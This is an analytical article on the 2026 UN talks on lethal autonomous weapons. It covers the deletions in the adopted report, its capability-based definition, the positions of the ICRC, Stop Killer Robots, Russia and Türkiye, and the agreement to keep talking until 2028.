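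Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on more changes on the last day. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the scope from all international law to the law of war. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

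| Measure | December 2025 text | July 2026 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| No change to mission parameters without a human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deactivation or a self-acting mechanism | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Defined perimeter | Yes | Only as a limit on space | Probably as a limit on space |
| Military targets only | Yes | No | Apparently not |
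| Predictable and reliable functioning | No | Yes | No |

The measure on mission parameters was still in the text on the final evening, when Türkiye put its own interpretation of it on record. The evidence that the other limits remained is indirect. Human Rights Watch does not include them among the deletions, and the chair said when presenting the report a week later that it specified how human judgement and control are exercised and listed relevant measures.

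Two of the deletions affect the case for physical limits, in opposite directions. The July draft required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. Without that requirement, the text sets a lower standard for the software and relies more on whatever operational limits remain. The other deletion removed the references to design, the stage at which engineers decide battery size, turning circle and sensor range. Without those references, a state could more easily argue that it meets the limits through orders to its crews, even if it buys a weapon that can fly for six hours.

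### A definition based on capability

The adopted report characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by a human operator, in a way that results in loss of life. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before adoption that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing." He said the group had considered wording based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it.

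Like the worst-case test, this definition depends on what the weapon could do, not what anyone wants it to do. A manufacturer can't avoid it by describing a drone as a reconnaissance aircraft or by recommending that a pilot choose the targets. Read literally, the definition includes a drone with its autonomous mode switched off, such as one that reviewers have approved for use in a town only if a person confirms each attack.

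Capability in this sense includes software as well as physical characteristics. If two drones have the same battery, camera and warhead, but only one has a program that selects targets, only that drone might meet the definition. A software update could add such a program, so a drone that was not an autonomous weapon when a state bought it could become one later.

The chair also distinguished between a category of targets and a specific group. If soldiers identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it, they have determined the group. If they tell the weapon to attack tanks and it selects which ones, it still counts as autonomous. On this reading, tight limits on area don't take a weapon outside the definition, so a drone that searches only a single field for tanks is still an autonomous weapon.

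In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari argues that the definition leaves important questions open about what equipment counts as part of a weapon. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that was merely useful, such as a weather station sending data to a missile battery. The new phrase is "operating together". If any of several networked sensors might supply the target, the weapon's components could change from one attack to the next. Equipment that isn't a weapon might then need an Article 36 review simply because it could contribute to an autonomous attack.

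Such reviews would be a burden, but there is good reason for some of them. A review of only a drone's battery and warhead would miss the harm the drone could do by sending false coordinates to other weapons.

### Limits as one condition among several

None of the main parties to the talks holds that physical limits are enough. They disagree about what else is needed and whether it requires new law.

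The ICRC wants to keep the limits on missions and add two restrictions on targets. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. A wounded soldier looks much like a resting one, and a smaller battery doesn't help a drone tell them apart. The ICRC also warns that police forces or criminals might acquire these weapons.

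The other restriction would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops and stop being one when they get off. A weapon that arrives after the troops have left would still have the same target profile, even though the bus is no longer a lawful target. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object during the flight. The restriction would therefore reduce the risk that a target's legal status changes on a long flight, without limiting flight time.

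Both proposals still depend partly on software. The owner of a camera-guided drone could comply with the ban by leaving infantry out of the target profile, and could add them later without changing the hardware. A radar-homing weapon would comply more securely because it can't search for people.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty to require meaningful human control and to ban both autonomous weapons that attack people and any system that troops cannot use under such control. In this view, limits on time, area and targets are a means of human control rather than a substitute for it, because they help a person foresee what the weapon will do. A drone confined to one square kilometre would still be unacceptable if nobody understood what it would attack there.

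Commenting on an earlier draft, Stop Killer Robots also argued that realistic simulations can give only indications of how simpler, deterministic systems will behave, and that they cannot reliably test more complex ones. This is a serious objection to reviewing a learned policy for a town, but a much weaker one for the empty sea, where the approval hardly depended on how the software would behave. The campaign demands control in a broad sense, which could include a tank commander deciding when to switch on an active protection system and keeping infantry away. Requiring a person to approve each shot could rule such systems out.

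Russia thinks existing law is sufficient. At the September preparatory meeting, it said that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that these weapons could reduce harm. It also called human control important for compliance with the law, but insisted that each state should decide what form that control takes.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations and does not require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the measure on mission parameters allows autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has already authorized. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, added that each state should conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations.

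There is a reasonable case for relying on existing law, because Article 51(4) already forbids attacks whose effects troops cannot limit, and it adapts to the weapon and the place in a way a fixed maximum range could not. The three results for the small drone all follow from rules that are nearly fifty years old. But each state applies those rules to its own weapons, usually in secret, and only a minority of states are known to carry out regular reviews. Two states could examine the same drone, reach opposite conclusions about using it in a town, and never have to explain the difference. A treaty with specific limits would at least give other governments something to check, though range is much easier to verify than the settings of a target profile.

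### The mandate to 2028

The September report went to a November 2026 conference of the convention's parties, which had to decide what to do next. Support for binding rules had grown. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, and halfway through the conference Stop Killer Robots reported in a headline that 98 supported a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations.

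UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed such a commitment, and that some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The conference's Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws said it was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

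The limits on targets, time and area will therefore remain proposals for at least two more years, while Article 36 and Article 51(4) continue to bind the states that have joined the protocol. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the convention, where no single government could block a treaty. Supporters of the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions succeeded that way. But the United States and Russia stayed out of both treaties and could do the same with one on autonomous weapons.
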